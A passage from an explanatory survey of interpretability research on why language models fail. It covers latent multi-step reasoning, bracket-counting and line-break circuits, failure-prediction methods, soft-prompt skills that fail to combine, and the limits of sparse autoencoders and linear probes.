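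He and colleagues also trained a model with extra questions that used the isolated facts only in the second step. The model did well on the original test, but its correct answers did not depend on a bridge that the logit lens could find. After fine-tuning, it memorized new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Its high accuracy on the original test had not revealed that it used a different mechanism, which failed when the facts changed.

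### Large models without written reasoning

Large models show a similar gap with facts they learn in fine-tuning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught invented facts to several models, including GPT-4o. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This may be because the real facts already appeared in combination with others in the pretraining text.

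*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses only facts that models are likely to know from pretraining. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model, tested by January 2026 | Two steps | Three steps |
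|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four steps. More capable models have appeared since, so these figures show a trend, not the current limit. The result for Gemini is less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt counted any response that returned written reasoning as wrong, but the model may sometimes have reasoned without returning the text.

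The figures for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini's two-step score was 46% and Claude's was 17%. Filler gives a model more positions in which to compute but adds no layers or facts, so some of the failures without it were not due to a missing ability. Claude's score also rose to 52% on facts that Greenblatt judged better known, so how firmly a model has learned the facts probably matters.

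Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Most of the advantage over guessing disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text. Every fact is in the prompt, so missing facts in the upper layers cannot be the cause. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a related test by Greenblatt, in which the prompt listed all the possible facts in tables. It solved two- and three-step problems perfectly when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables.

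### Whether an absence can be a cause

In Zhang and colleagues' standard model, no feature appears to be broken. The states at layer 5 represent the bridge and the relation correctly, and the upper layers do what they learned from training on single facts. The failure can still be traced to layers 6 to 8, since blocking attention showed that two-step questions depend on them, and giving them extra training reduced the failure. Three layers out of eight are not a small set of parts, but their fault is simple to describe: they cannot look up the isolated facts.

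There is good reason to blame the upper layers in the standard model and the representation of the bridge in Fu and colleagues' looped model, though one could also blame the fit between the layers, and Zhang and colleagues call the problem a mismatch. In the standard model, improving the bridge's form would not be enough if the upper layers have no copy of the fact to retrieve. In the looped model, the fact was available, and changing the bridge's form was enough.

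A feature is something the network represents, so a missing lookup is not a feature. Ablation would not reveal it, just as it would not reveal a feature that should have stopped an invented answer but stayed inactive. Comparing the failed question with one the network answers correctly can reveal it. The answer appears after layer 5 if the second fact is a combined one, and never appears if that fact is isolated.

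Treating an absence as a cause raises a familiar philosophical difficulty. When a plant dies because nobody watered it, we blame the gardener and not everyone else who failed to water it, because watering was the gardener's job. The upper layers of a network likewise lack many abilities that have nothing to do with a given error. The missing lookup matters because the same layers perform it for combined facts, and the two-stage method cannot work without it. It is therefore reasonable to count those layers as a local cause, even though no feature in them is at fault. If a network never succeeds at a task, as with GPT-2 and four parentheses, the researcher has to decide on other grounds what the network should have contained.

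## Failures predicted from a circuit before they were observed

In most of the cases so far, researchers knew about the failure before they explained it. They used that knowledge to choose which parts to blame, which repair to try and which runs to compare, so an explanation can fit all the evidence and still be wrong. Prediction is the strongest of the four tests because researchers can't tailor these choices to a failure they haven't seen. If a circuit implies that a network will fail on inputs nobody has tried, anyone can check by running the network on them.

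### Counting brackets by averaging

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in equally capable ordinary "dense" transformers, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

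One task is to close a list. In Python, a flat list ends in one closing square bracket, and a list inside another list ends in two. The model's circuit decides between them in three steps:

1. It detects open brackets. An open bracket activates a few numbers in the residual stream, and a head in layer 2 combines them into one signal.
2. It averages this signal over the context. The head gives every token nearly the same attention score, so each of n tokens receives a share of about 1/n. The head's output stands for the depth of nesting.
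3. It compares the average with a threshold. A head in layer 4 normally directs its attention to a "sink", which adds nothing to the output. If the depth signal is strong enough to outweigh the sink, the head promotes two closing brackets.

If we count 1 for each open bracket and 0 for every other token, the depth signal is

depth = (number of open brackets) / n

Suppose that the threshold is 0.15. In a context of 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the circuit closes both correctly. In a context of 20 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.1, and the circuit closes it as if it were flat. A stray open bracket causes the opposite error. If one appears before the flat list, there are two open brackets in 11 tokens. Their average is 0.18, so the circuit writes two closing brackets where one is correct. Without stray brackets,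 the circuit is right about both kinds of list only if

1/n < 0.15 < 2/n

which holds for contexts of 7 to 13 tokens.

Gao and colleagues predicted from the extracted circuit that the model would fail on long lists and stray brackets, and they observed both failures. When they put unmatched open brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with one. The long-list failure occurred in the full model as well as the extracted circuit, and it closely tracked the weakening of the depth signal.

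Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so sparse training did not cause the weakness. The dense models may average in the same way, but the shared failure doesn't prove it.

### Parts that work as they did in training

On a long list, the detectors still respond to open brackets, the averaging head still weights every token equally, and the threshold is the same as in training. The failure comes from the averaging, because an average reflects nesting depth only while the context length stays within a certain range. Length alone can therefore make an attention head's output misleading, as the calculation with 10,000 tokens in the first section suggested.

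This account does well on most of the tests for a local cause. The circuit is small, it predicted the failures, and the depth signal weakened as the errors appeared. Gao and colleagues did not try to repair the model, so selectivity remains untested. Multiplying the depth signal by n would turn the average back into a count and should correct the errors on long lists. Stray brackets would need a different repair, because the circuit would still count brackets in comments along with those in the list.

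The circuit may not describe the model accurately. While simplifying it by hand, Gao and colleagues removed parts of layer 3 that seemed to amplify the depth signal from layer 2, then strengthened the layer-2 signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, although their checks suggested that the parts removed here were redundant. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard, which requires any two internal states that an explanation treats as equivalent to be interchangeable. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* later reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the models' "true computations".

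The successful predictions partly answer this objection for the bracket circuit, because the complete model failed in the way averaging implies. They are stronger evidence for the general method of averaging and comparing than for the exact list of parts.

### A string that disrupts line breaks

A similar prediction succeeded in a much larger model. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text with fixed-width lines, which requires estimating how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that several attention heads jointly compute this count, using the previous line break as a reference point.

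They then looked at what the important heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which are records of changes to computer code, some of these heads attend to the string "@@" instead of the previous line break. This makes sense in a diff, because "@@" is a delimiter and the line's real text may start after it. The researchers expected the same string to disrupt the heads in ordinary prose, so they inserted it into a passage without changing the line lengths. The heads attended to it, and the model, which had originally given a line break a probability of 0.79, became much less likely to predict one.

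To see whether any odd insertion would disrupt the line break prediction, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the model's top prediction. A few, mostly strings that occur in code, disrupted the prediction substantially, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line break. This supports the proposed mechanism, though making the heads ignore the inserted string would test it more directly. The heads are not defective, since they apply a cue that is useful in git diffs to a text where it means nothing.

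### Checking whether a known mechanism produced the answer

These predictions required someone to study a circuit and think of inputs that would defeat it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a more automatic method to predict whether a model would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. They tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism. In one, PriceTag, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds.

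They first find the part of the residual stream that carries an important intermediate variable, such as the result of a comparison. Patching then combines two runs:

new state = familiar run's state outside that part + unfamiliar run's state inside it

The main method, counterfactual simulation, transplants the variable from the model's run on an unfamiliar prompt into its runs on several familiar prompts that it answered correctly. If those runs then give the answer that the model gave to the unfamiliar prompt, the known mechanism probably produced that answer, and the method predicts that it is correct. Otherwise, the method predicts an error. It needs no examples of wrong answers. Value probing, which needs less computation, trains a probe to recognize the variable's possible values and predicts an error when the model's internal state doesn't clearly match any of them.

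The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer, and with probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones without regard to mechanism. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table's confidence column gives the best of several versions, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt.

| Task and change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
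|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Mary-and-John task, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following instructions, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
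| Following instructions, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

On familiar PriceTag prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. Many internal signals accompany correct answers on familiar prompts, but few still do after the prompts change, and those are mostly the signals the model uses to produce its answers.

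The advantage shrinks when researchers know less about the mechanism. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers subjects from law to algebra that share little except their format. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence.

A low score suggests the known mechanism did not produce the answer, but it doesn't identify what did. A high score can mislead too. Huang and colleagues found that some states in early layers strongly affect the answer but predict correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when its final answer is wrong. If so, those errors arise in later layers.

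### Shared circuits in arithmetic

Two studies examine whether a model generalizes better when it uses the same parts for different versions of a task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measures how much ablating each connection in a model would change the model's performance on one version. It ranks the connections by this effect and correlates the rankings for two versions to measure how similar their circuits are.

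Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2B adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. At a correlation of 0.6 or more, the combinations formed about five groups. Sums that put the longer number first were in a different group from sums that put it second. Since order doesn't matter in addition, Sun took this as a sign that the model had not learned a general method and expected its accuracy to depend on the order. Accuracy did differ between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%.

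Microsoft's phi-1.5 had a similar weakness in logic. In expressions containing only "not", "True" and "False", parentheses never change the result, yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the result, so the model should use different circuits. It did, and its accuracy was much more stable. Different circuits are therefore a warning only if the model should handle both kinds of input in the same way, which the researcher has to know in advance.

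De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in words. For each format, they defined a model's circuit as the 1% of feed-forward neurons that contributed most to its own answers, right or wrong. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either.

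| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, compared with about 1% for neurons chosen at random. Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more were more accurate in English.

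The digit circuit also helped to predict which problems a model would solve. An answer in words was almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little to it, and more likely to be right, though not certain to be, when the circuit contributed a lot. Failure was therefore easier to predict than success, as expected if the circuit is necessary but other steps can also go wrong. These contributions were estimated from gradients, so the researchers repeated the test with actual patching. In that test, the circuit's effect correlated positively with correctness in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format.

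A model's uncertainty about its next token, a much simpler measure, often predicted correctness better than the digit circuit did. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty accounted for 20.4% of the variation in correctness in Spanish, against 5.3% for the circuit. The figures were 11.1% and 6.0% in Italian, and 11.9% and 11.0% in English. The circuit still added information in all three languages.

De Varda and colleagues say that they have no theory of why overlap predicts generalization, or of when it should stop doing so. They also don't know what the shared neurons compute. This makes their predictions less informative than those from the bracket circuit, which implied the direction of the model's errors and why it would do worse on longer lists.

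### Signs of a rule that do not produce it

An internal pattern can predict how a network will behave on new inputs without causing that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could learn to check whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or whether it was properly nested. Both rules classified all the training strings correctly, but they give different answers for a string like "))((", which has equal numbers of each parenthesis but is not properly nested.

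Li and colleagues found that some networks had attention heads that tracked whether closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones at each point. They identified these heads using familiar strings, and networks that had them usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. They then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Networks in which one type of tracking head was active became worse at applying the nesting rule. Networks with the other, more common type became better at it, so those heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

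For this reason, a correct prediction establishes a local cause only if it follows from an account of how the parts produce the failure, and that account passes the route test. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows that a prediction can be useful without such an account. Its linear probes use a model's activations from before it starts to answer to estimate whether it will solve a mathematics or coding problem. These estimates can help to decide which model should receive the question.

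Li and colleagues also found that experiments on familiar inputs can miss parts of a network that matter on unfamiliar ones. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Some one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, a rule that could not have produced their high accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training survived and that the network learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

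### Larger models and less familiar tasks

Gao and colleagues could predict the bracket failures because the circuit was simple enough to understand. They chose three circuits to examine closely, partly because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability, and the researchers doubt that such models will ever be as efficient. They also say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

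One possible way around this difficulty is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. In an early test, Gao and colleagues found a feature in the sparse model that represented whether a text had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. When they changed this feature and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other kind of mark. They have not yet used this method to predict a failure in a large model.

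The other methods also depend on prior knowledge. Huang and colleagues' method requires a mechanism that has already been identified, and de Varda and colleagues' method requires a format in which the model already does well. Line breaking in Claude is an exception to the limit on size, but it is a common, well-defined task that the model performs reliably.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to test whether interpretability can predict failures on much harder problems. Entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem and decide whether it would also solve variants of that problem, such as one that changes the side lengths of a triangle. The organizers planned to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and to let entrants use a model's weights, activations and output probabilities.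 A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion weights, for which methods such as sparse autoencoders are more practical.

In the organizers' own trial on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe on the activations was right 58.37% of the time (±7.5 percentage points), little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69.23% of the time (± about 10 points). Neither method used a circuit. The organizers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 but do not appear to have published results yet.

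## Learned skills that fail together with no local cause found

Gao and colleagues first understood a circuit and then predicted where it would fail. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the researchers instead started by producing a severe, repeatable failure, then looked for a few internal parts that could explain it but found none.

### Two skills in one prompt

Each skill in this study is a soft prompt made of 20 extra vectors, which sit in the prompt beside the token vectors. Training adjusts these vectors directly while the model's weights stay fixed.

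Six of the skills transform strings of digits. One shifts the string left by moving the first digit to the end, and another swaps the digits in each neighbouring pair. If a prompt contains the "shift left" block, then the "swap pairs" block, then 26647378, the model should in effect compute

26647378 → 66473782 → 66747328

and output the last number. If it skipped the shift it would answer 62463787, and if it skipped the swap it would answer 66473782.

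The researchers trained each digit skill alongside operations the model already knew, such as reversing a string, but never alongside another new skill. They then tested 27 ordered pairs of skills on four models, leaving out three other pairs in which the second skill would undo the first or have no visible effect. Another six skills edit a short record, for example by putting a surname in capitals or doubling a total.

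With one call, the model receives both blocks and must give the final answer directly. With two calls, the first call contains only the first block, and the model's answer becomes the input to a second call that contains only the second block.

| Task | Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
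| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% figure is lower because one training run of one skill failed on that model. Without the set of skills that includes it, two calls reach 98.1%.

Using two calls gives the model more computation and a written intermediate result, much as written reasoning does in two-step recall. But the gap is unlikely to mean only that these models can't carry out two operations in a single call. When the researchers paired the same digit skills with the familiar operations from training, median one-call accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models. Qwen2.5-1.5B was less reliable than the others, falling below 90% in about a quarter of combinations when the familiar operation came first.

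### Ruling out simple causes

Nearly all the skills worked well alone. Of the 72 digit skills the researchers trained, 70 scored at least 90% on strings of the length used in the tests. Pairs of skills still failed when the researchers analyzed only skills that had passed a stricter check on other lengths.

The wrong answers did not reveal a common fault either. Most of the wrong digit answers matched neither a skipped first step nor a skipped second step, and those that did match more often fit a skipped first step. With records, the second step was missing more often, since the first edit appeared in 60 to 72% of outputs and the second in only 10 to 30%.

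Position is a more plausible cause. The second block moves the digits 20 positions further from the first, and a transformer's attention depends partly on position. When the researchers skipped 20 position numbers without inserting anything, the first skill almost vanished from the output in 63 of 66 cases, even though no second skill was present.

They therefore retrained the digit skills with random vectors or neutral text inserted in half of the training prompts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, all 18 retrained skills withstood 20 random vectors, though an empty gap still disrupted them. Median accuracy on pairs was still only 0.3%. On Gemma, 15 of the 18 retrained skills withstood even the gap, but median accuracy on pairs was zero, so sensitivity to position can't fully explain the failures on pairs there.

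A trained block might also do harm because its vectors are large. To test this, the researchers replaced the second block with random vectors of the same number and sizes. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the first skill usually survived the random block but not the trained one in all but two of the 27 pairs. The same was true of all but four pairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The number and size of the vectors are therefore not enough to explain the failure on these two models. Only 9 pairs on Gemma and 12 on Qwen2.5-7B showed this difference, mostly because the random block was already disruptive, so the test was inconclusive on those models. The researchers also changed the criterion for this test after seeing some of the results.

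### Blocks that do the same job but are not interchangeable

A skill may fail when combined with an operation it was not trained with. To test this while holding the operation fixed, the researchers trained a new block on Qwen2.5-1.5B to reverse strings, which the model could already do in response to a familiar token. The new block scored 100% alone. The first skill's effect was present in at least 96.9% of outputs when the familiar token triggered the reversal, but in less than 20% of outputs in 16 of 18 cases when the new block did.

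The skills had trained beside the familiar token but not the new block, so unfamiliarity could still be the reason. In another experiment, the researchers retrained each skill beside other learned skills, whose vectors they kept fixed. They then tested each retrained skill with those same skills, with new blocks that perform the same operations, and with operations it had not trained beside.

| Partner in the test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
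|---|---|---|
| Block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| Block for an operation left out of training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are median accuracies in one call. Every retrained skill and every new block scored at least 90% on its own. The new blocks started training from the same vectors as the blocks they replaced and differed only in which examples they learned from.

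The skills had mostly learned to work with particular vectors. A skill that had learned to work with "swap pairs" in general should accept any block that swaps pairs. The fault seems to lie in the fit between the two blocks rather than in either one, because each works alone and the retrained skill works with its original partner. This is the study's most informative result, but the researchers planned the replacement after seeing their main findings, and they tested only two models and one way of training.

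### Searching inside the model

The internal tests on digits mostly cover cases in which the first skill loses its effect. Each case is one pair of skills from one training run on one model.

The researchers began with transplants, a form of activation patching. They copied the residual stream at one layer from a run in which the first skill worked into the failing run, at the digits, at the equals sign after them, or at both. For each case, they chose the source, position and layer using 300 inputs and tested the choice on 500 others. Accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases on the three smaller models. In 18 of the 19, the transplant also did clearly better than one from a run with the wrong skill.

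These successes are weaker evidence of a local cause than they appear. A gain of 10 points can leave most answers wrong, and a patch can restore an answer without acting on the cause of the failure. In 12 of the 19 cases, the target answer could be determined from the source run's answer. For example, one skill is to write 1 for even digits and 0 for odd ones, and the source run used a familiar operation that does the opposite. In such cases, the transplant may have supplied most of the answer instead of restoring a missing step. On Qwen2.5-7B, a wider search succeeded at a single layer in one of eight cases, and replacing several neighbouring layers at once succeeded in one of five.

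If all these failures arose at one stage of processing, the same transplant should help in most cases. The researchers therefore fixed one source, position and layer for each model. For every model, the best choice was the digits at layer 15. Across 39 cases, this transplant beat every control in only 7, or in 17 counting only controls at the same position. This test scored how strongly the model favoured the correct first digit, not whether the whole answer was right, so 7 of 39 can't be compared directly with 19 of 30.

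The researchers found no local cause by ablation. They identified the activations at the equals sign from which a probe could best read the first skill's activity, and fixed up to 256 of them at their averages. In all 32 cases, the first skill was as accurate as before when run alone, so it evidently did not depend on the information the probe read there. Steering along several candidate directions did not repair any case either.

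Next, they prevented the digits and everything after them from attending to the second block. The first skill stayed lost in all 22 cases. This doesn't rule out the second block as the cause, because a block that nothing can attend to leaves a gap of 20 empty positions, and these skills also fail after an empty gap. They then hid the block only in early layers, which avoids removing it altogether. This met the criteria for a repair in none of the 22 cases. Six of the 44 individual tests raised accuracy by at least 10 points, but they failed the comparison with controls or the correction for multiple testing.

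The researchers also considered whether a few attention heads carry the first skill's information and stop reading it when a second block arrives. This account makes three predictions, and all of them failed:

- Blocking a small set of heads should disable the skill. Sets of at most 16 heads did so for 3 of 9 skills tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 2 of 9 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and none of 3 on Qwen2.5-7B, where the criterion required two thirds.
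- The heads should attend less to the skill's block whenever the skill is lost. After an empty gap, the skill's effect was almost gone, but the heads gave its block about 90 to 100% of their usual attention.
- Restoring the heads' normal outputs should restore the combination. It raised accuracy by less than one point.

The heads may still have read different information from the block, since the amount of attention doesn't show what a head passes on.

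The researchers came closest to locating the failure in the records, where the second edit is usually the one that disappears. When they stopped the second block from attending to the first on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the second edit appeared in 62% of outputs instead of 18%. Blocking this attention in only the first third of the layers achieved most of the gain. However, a third of the layers is not a small set of parts, and the pattern did not meet the criteria for any explanation the researchers had specified beforehand.

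Finally, the study tested whether internal measurements of each skill alone could predict which digit pairs would fail. None of eight tests on two models gave a significant result, so nothing in the study passes the prediction test for a local cause.

### Repairing one pair at a time

The failure is fairly easy to repair once the failing pair is known. The researchers retrained only one of the two blocks on examples of the combined task. With eight examples, median accuracy on the pair rose from near zero to between 4% and 52%, depending on the model and the set of skills, but the retrained skill then scored only 1 to 23% alone. Adding eight examples of its original task kept it at 89 to 99%. With 1,024 combined examples, and examples of the original task again mixed in, 26 of 27 pairs on each of the three smaller models reached 95%. With the largest numbers of examples tested, neither skill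 in any pair lost more than 5 points.

These repairs did not make a block compatible with other blocks in general. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers repaired each second skill together with all but one of its possible first skills. Accuracy was 90.4% with the first skills used in the repair and 10.4% with the one left out, compared with 5.7% before repair. If a single fault in the second block caused all its failures, correcting it should have fixed the failures with the left-out skill too. The result is evidence against such a fault, though training may have produced a repair specific to the first skills used even if a general one existed.

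### What an empty search can mean

The researchers say the failure could come from a distributed interaction, but they do not claim to have shown this. They also leave open that the cause is at a site they did not test, or that their interventions misrepresent how the model works.

A distributed interaction would explain why the search found so little, since changing one part at a time misses redundant causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) adds that redundant causes acting at the same time may be harder to find than backups, because nothing indicates which components to change together. The ablation results and the dependence on particular pairs of blocks are both consistent with a distributed interaction. But two blocks can also interfere with each other through a few features, so their interaction need not be widely distributed.

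The searches were not exhaustive. The digit transplants changed only positions after both blocks, not those in the second block, even though the second block's positions gave one of the clearest effects in the record task. The searches covered whole internal states, selected coordinates and attention heads, but not features from a sparse autoencoder. Most of the criteria also required one mechanism to explain a majority of cases, but the 27 pairs could fail for many different local reasons. If so, transplants would be expected to work at different places in different cases.

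*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This could have produced some of the 19 successful transplants. It is less likely to explain why so many other interventions had no effect, though an intervention that disrupts the model can also hide a real repair.

The behavioural evidence that these failures depend on the fit between two blocks is much stronger than the evidence about what happens inside the model. The behavioural evidence is compatible with the failures involving either a few internal features or thousands.

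### From learned vectors to ordinary prompts

Soft prompts are inputs that no text could produce. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that they occupy different regions of the space of input vectors from natural language. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) adds that a transformer is trained only on the vectors of its vocabulary, so it never learns about the space between them and may respond erratically to inputs from there. Translating a soft prompt into the nearest words does not help much, because the result is often misleading and can even contradict the task, as *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) notes. Training on text gives a model no reason to learn how two soft prompts should combine, so some of the failure to combine them may be peculiar to artificial inputs.

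The researchers tested this by replacing the soft prompts for record editing with written instructions and worked examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, when the two skills edited different fields, written instructions did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of 18 pairs, while soft prompts failed on all 18. When both skills changed the total, so that their order mattered, all six pairs failed with written instructions, by an average of 63 points. The instructions and examples also gave the model more information than the soft prompts did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text. Still, it suggests that soft prompts exaggerate a difficulty that ordinary prompts also have.

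*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026), whose training method and digit tasks the study adopted, reported that skills learned separately as soft prompts can work together without joint training. Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. One test in that paper pairs "shift right" with a skill that marks digits as even or odd, and pools the results for the two orders because both have the same correct answer. In the study's rerun of this test with its own skills, accuracy was 12.5 to 13.6% with the shift first and 44.0 to 89.8% with it second.

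Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, had more success with larger blocks of 256 vectors. They trained one block each for mathematics, coding, science and following instructions, and placed all four in the same prompt. The model's average score rose from 50.41 to 67.83, slightly above the 66.61 from using a separate specialist model for each skill. They too had inserted unrelated text before the block in half of the training examples, but the average was still 64.50 without this step. Each of their benchmarks mainly calls for one of the four skills, whereas the digit tasks require applying one skill to the result of another. Separately trained blocks can share a prompt and remain effective, though passing a result between them may be much harder.

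## When the feature decomposition itself stops working on new inputs

The search through the soft-prompt failures did not use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and adding them might not have shown whether those failures trace to particular features. Researchers train an SAE on a sample of activations, so its dictionary of features suits the inputs in that sample. The inputs that make a network fail are often different from those in the sample. If the dictionary misdescribes them, a failure with a simple local cause can appear to have no such cause.

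### A linear concept that a linear probe misreads

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe how this can happen even in a network that represents every concept as a direction. In their model,

y = Wz

where z lists the strengths of all the concepts, y is the activation vector, and each column of W is one concept's direction. Under superposition there are more concepts than dimensions, so many different z's produce the same y. One can recover the right z only by assuming that few concepts are active at a time.

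*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, distinguishes storing concepts linearly, as this equation does, from reading them linearly, as a probe does. Suppose there are m concepts and at most k are active at once. Classical results imply that k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, to read them non-linearly. Garg and colleagues prove that reading them linearly takes at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k). For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put these figures at about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical language model has 4,096, enough for the non-linear method but far too few for the linear one.

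The paper's simplest example has three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two concepts active at once. The training data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A probe must detect whether the first concept's strength is above 0.5.

Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Let the three directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), so that

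y = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃)

In training, the third concept is always absent when the first is present, so the first number in y is then z₁. When the first concept is absent, that number is −z₃, which is never positive. A probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 0.5 therefore makes no mistakes in training. A new input with z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6 has activations (0.3, −0.6), so the probe wrongly outputs no. For this combination, z₁ is the first number minus the second, 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9. The boundary between yes and no is straight in terms of the concepts but bends in terms of the activations, and the training data cover only one side of the bend.

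A standard SAE can fail in the same way. Its encoder computes each feature's strength from one weighted sum of the activations and sets negative results to zero. A sum that returns the first number gives the correct strength on every training input but gives 0.3 on the new input. No single weighted sum gives the correct strength on both sides of the bend.

Sparse coding, an older method, does without a trained encoder. For each input it searches for the strengths h that minimize

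½·|y − Wh|² + λ·(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second favours explanations with few active concepts. In the example, strengths can't be negative, so the only pair of concepts that can produce (0.3, −0.6) is the first and third, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6. Using the first and second concepts would require a strength of −0.6 for the second, and using the second and third would require −0.3 for the third. The calculation uses only the activations and the directions, so it doesn't matter whether the combination occurred in training.

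The network may be no better at reading the new combination than the probe. A single neuron, like a single output of the SAE's encoder, can't fit the bend. Several neurons together could, but training on the two familiar combinations doesn't require them to. If they don't, the model misreads the first concept because the two directions overlap, and the probe's error reproduces the model's. If later layers do read the concept correctly, the probe's error doesn't show how the model reads it.

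### Sparse coding needs a good dictionary

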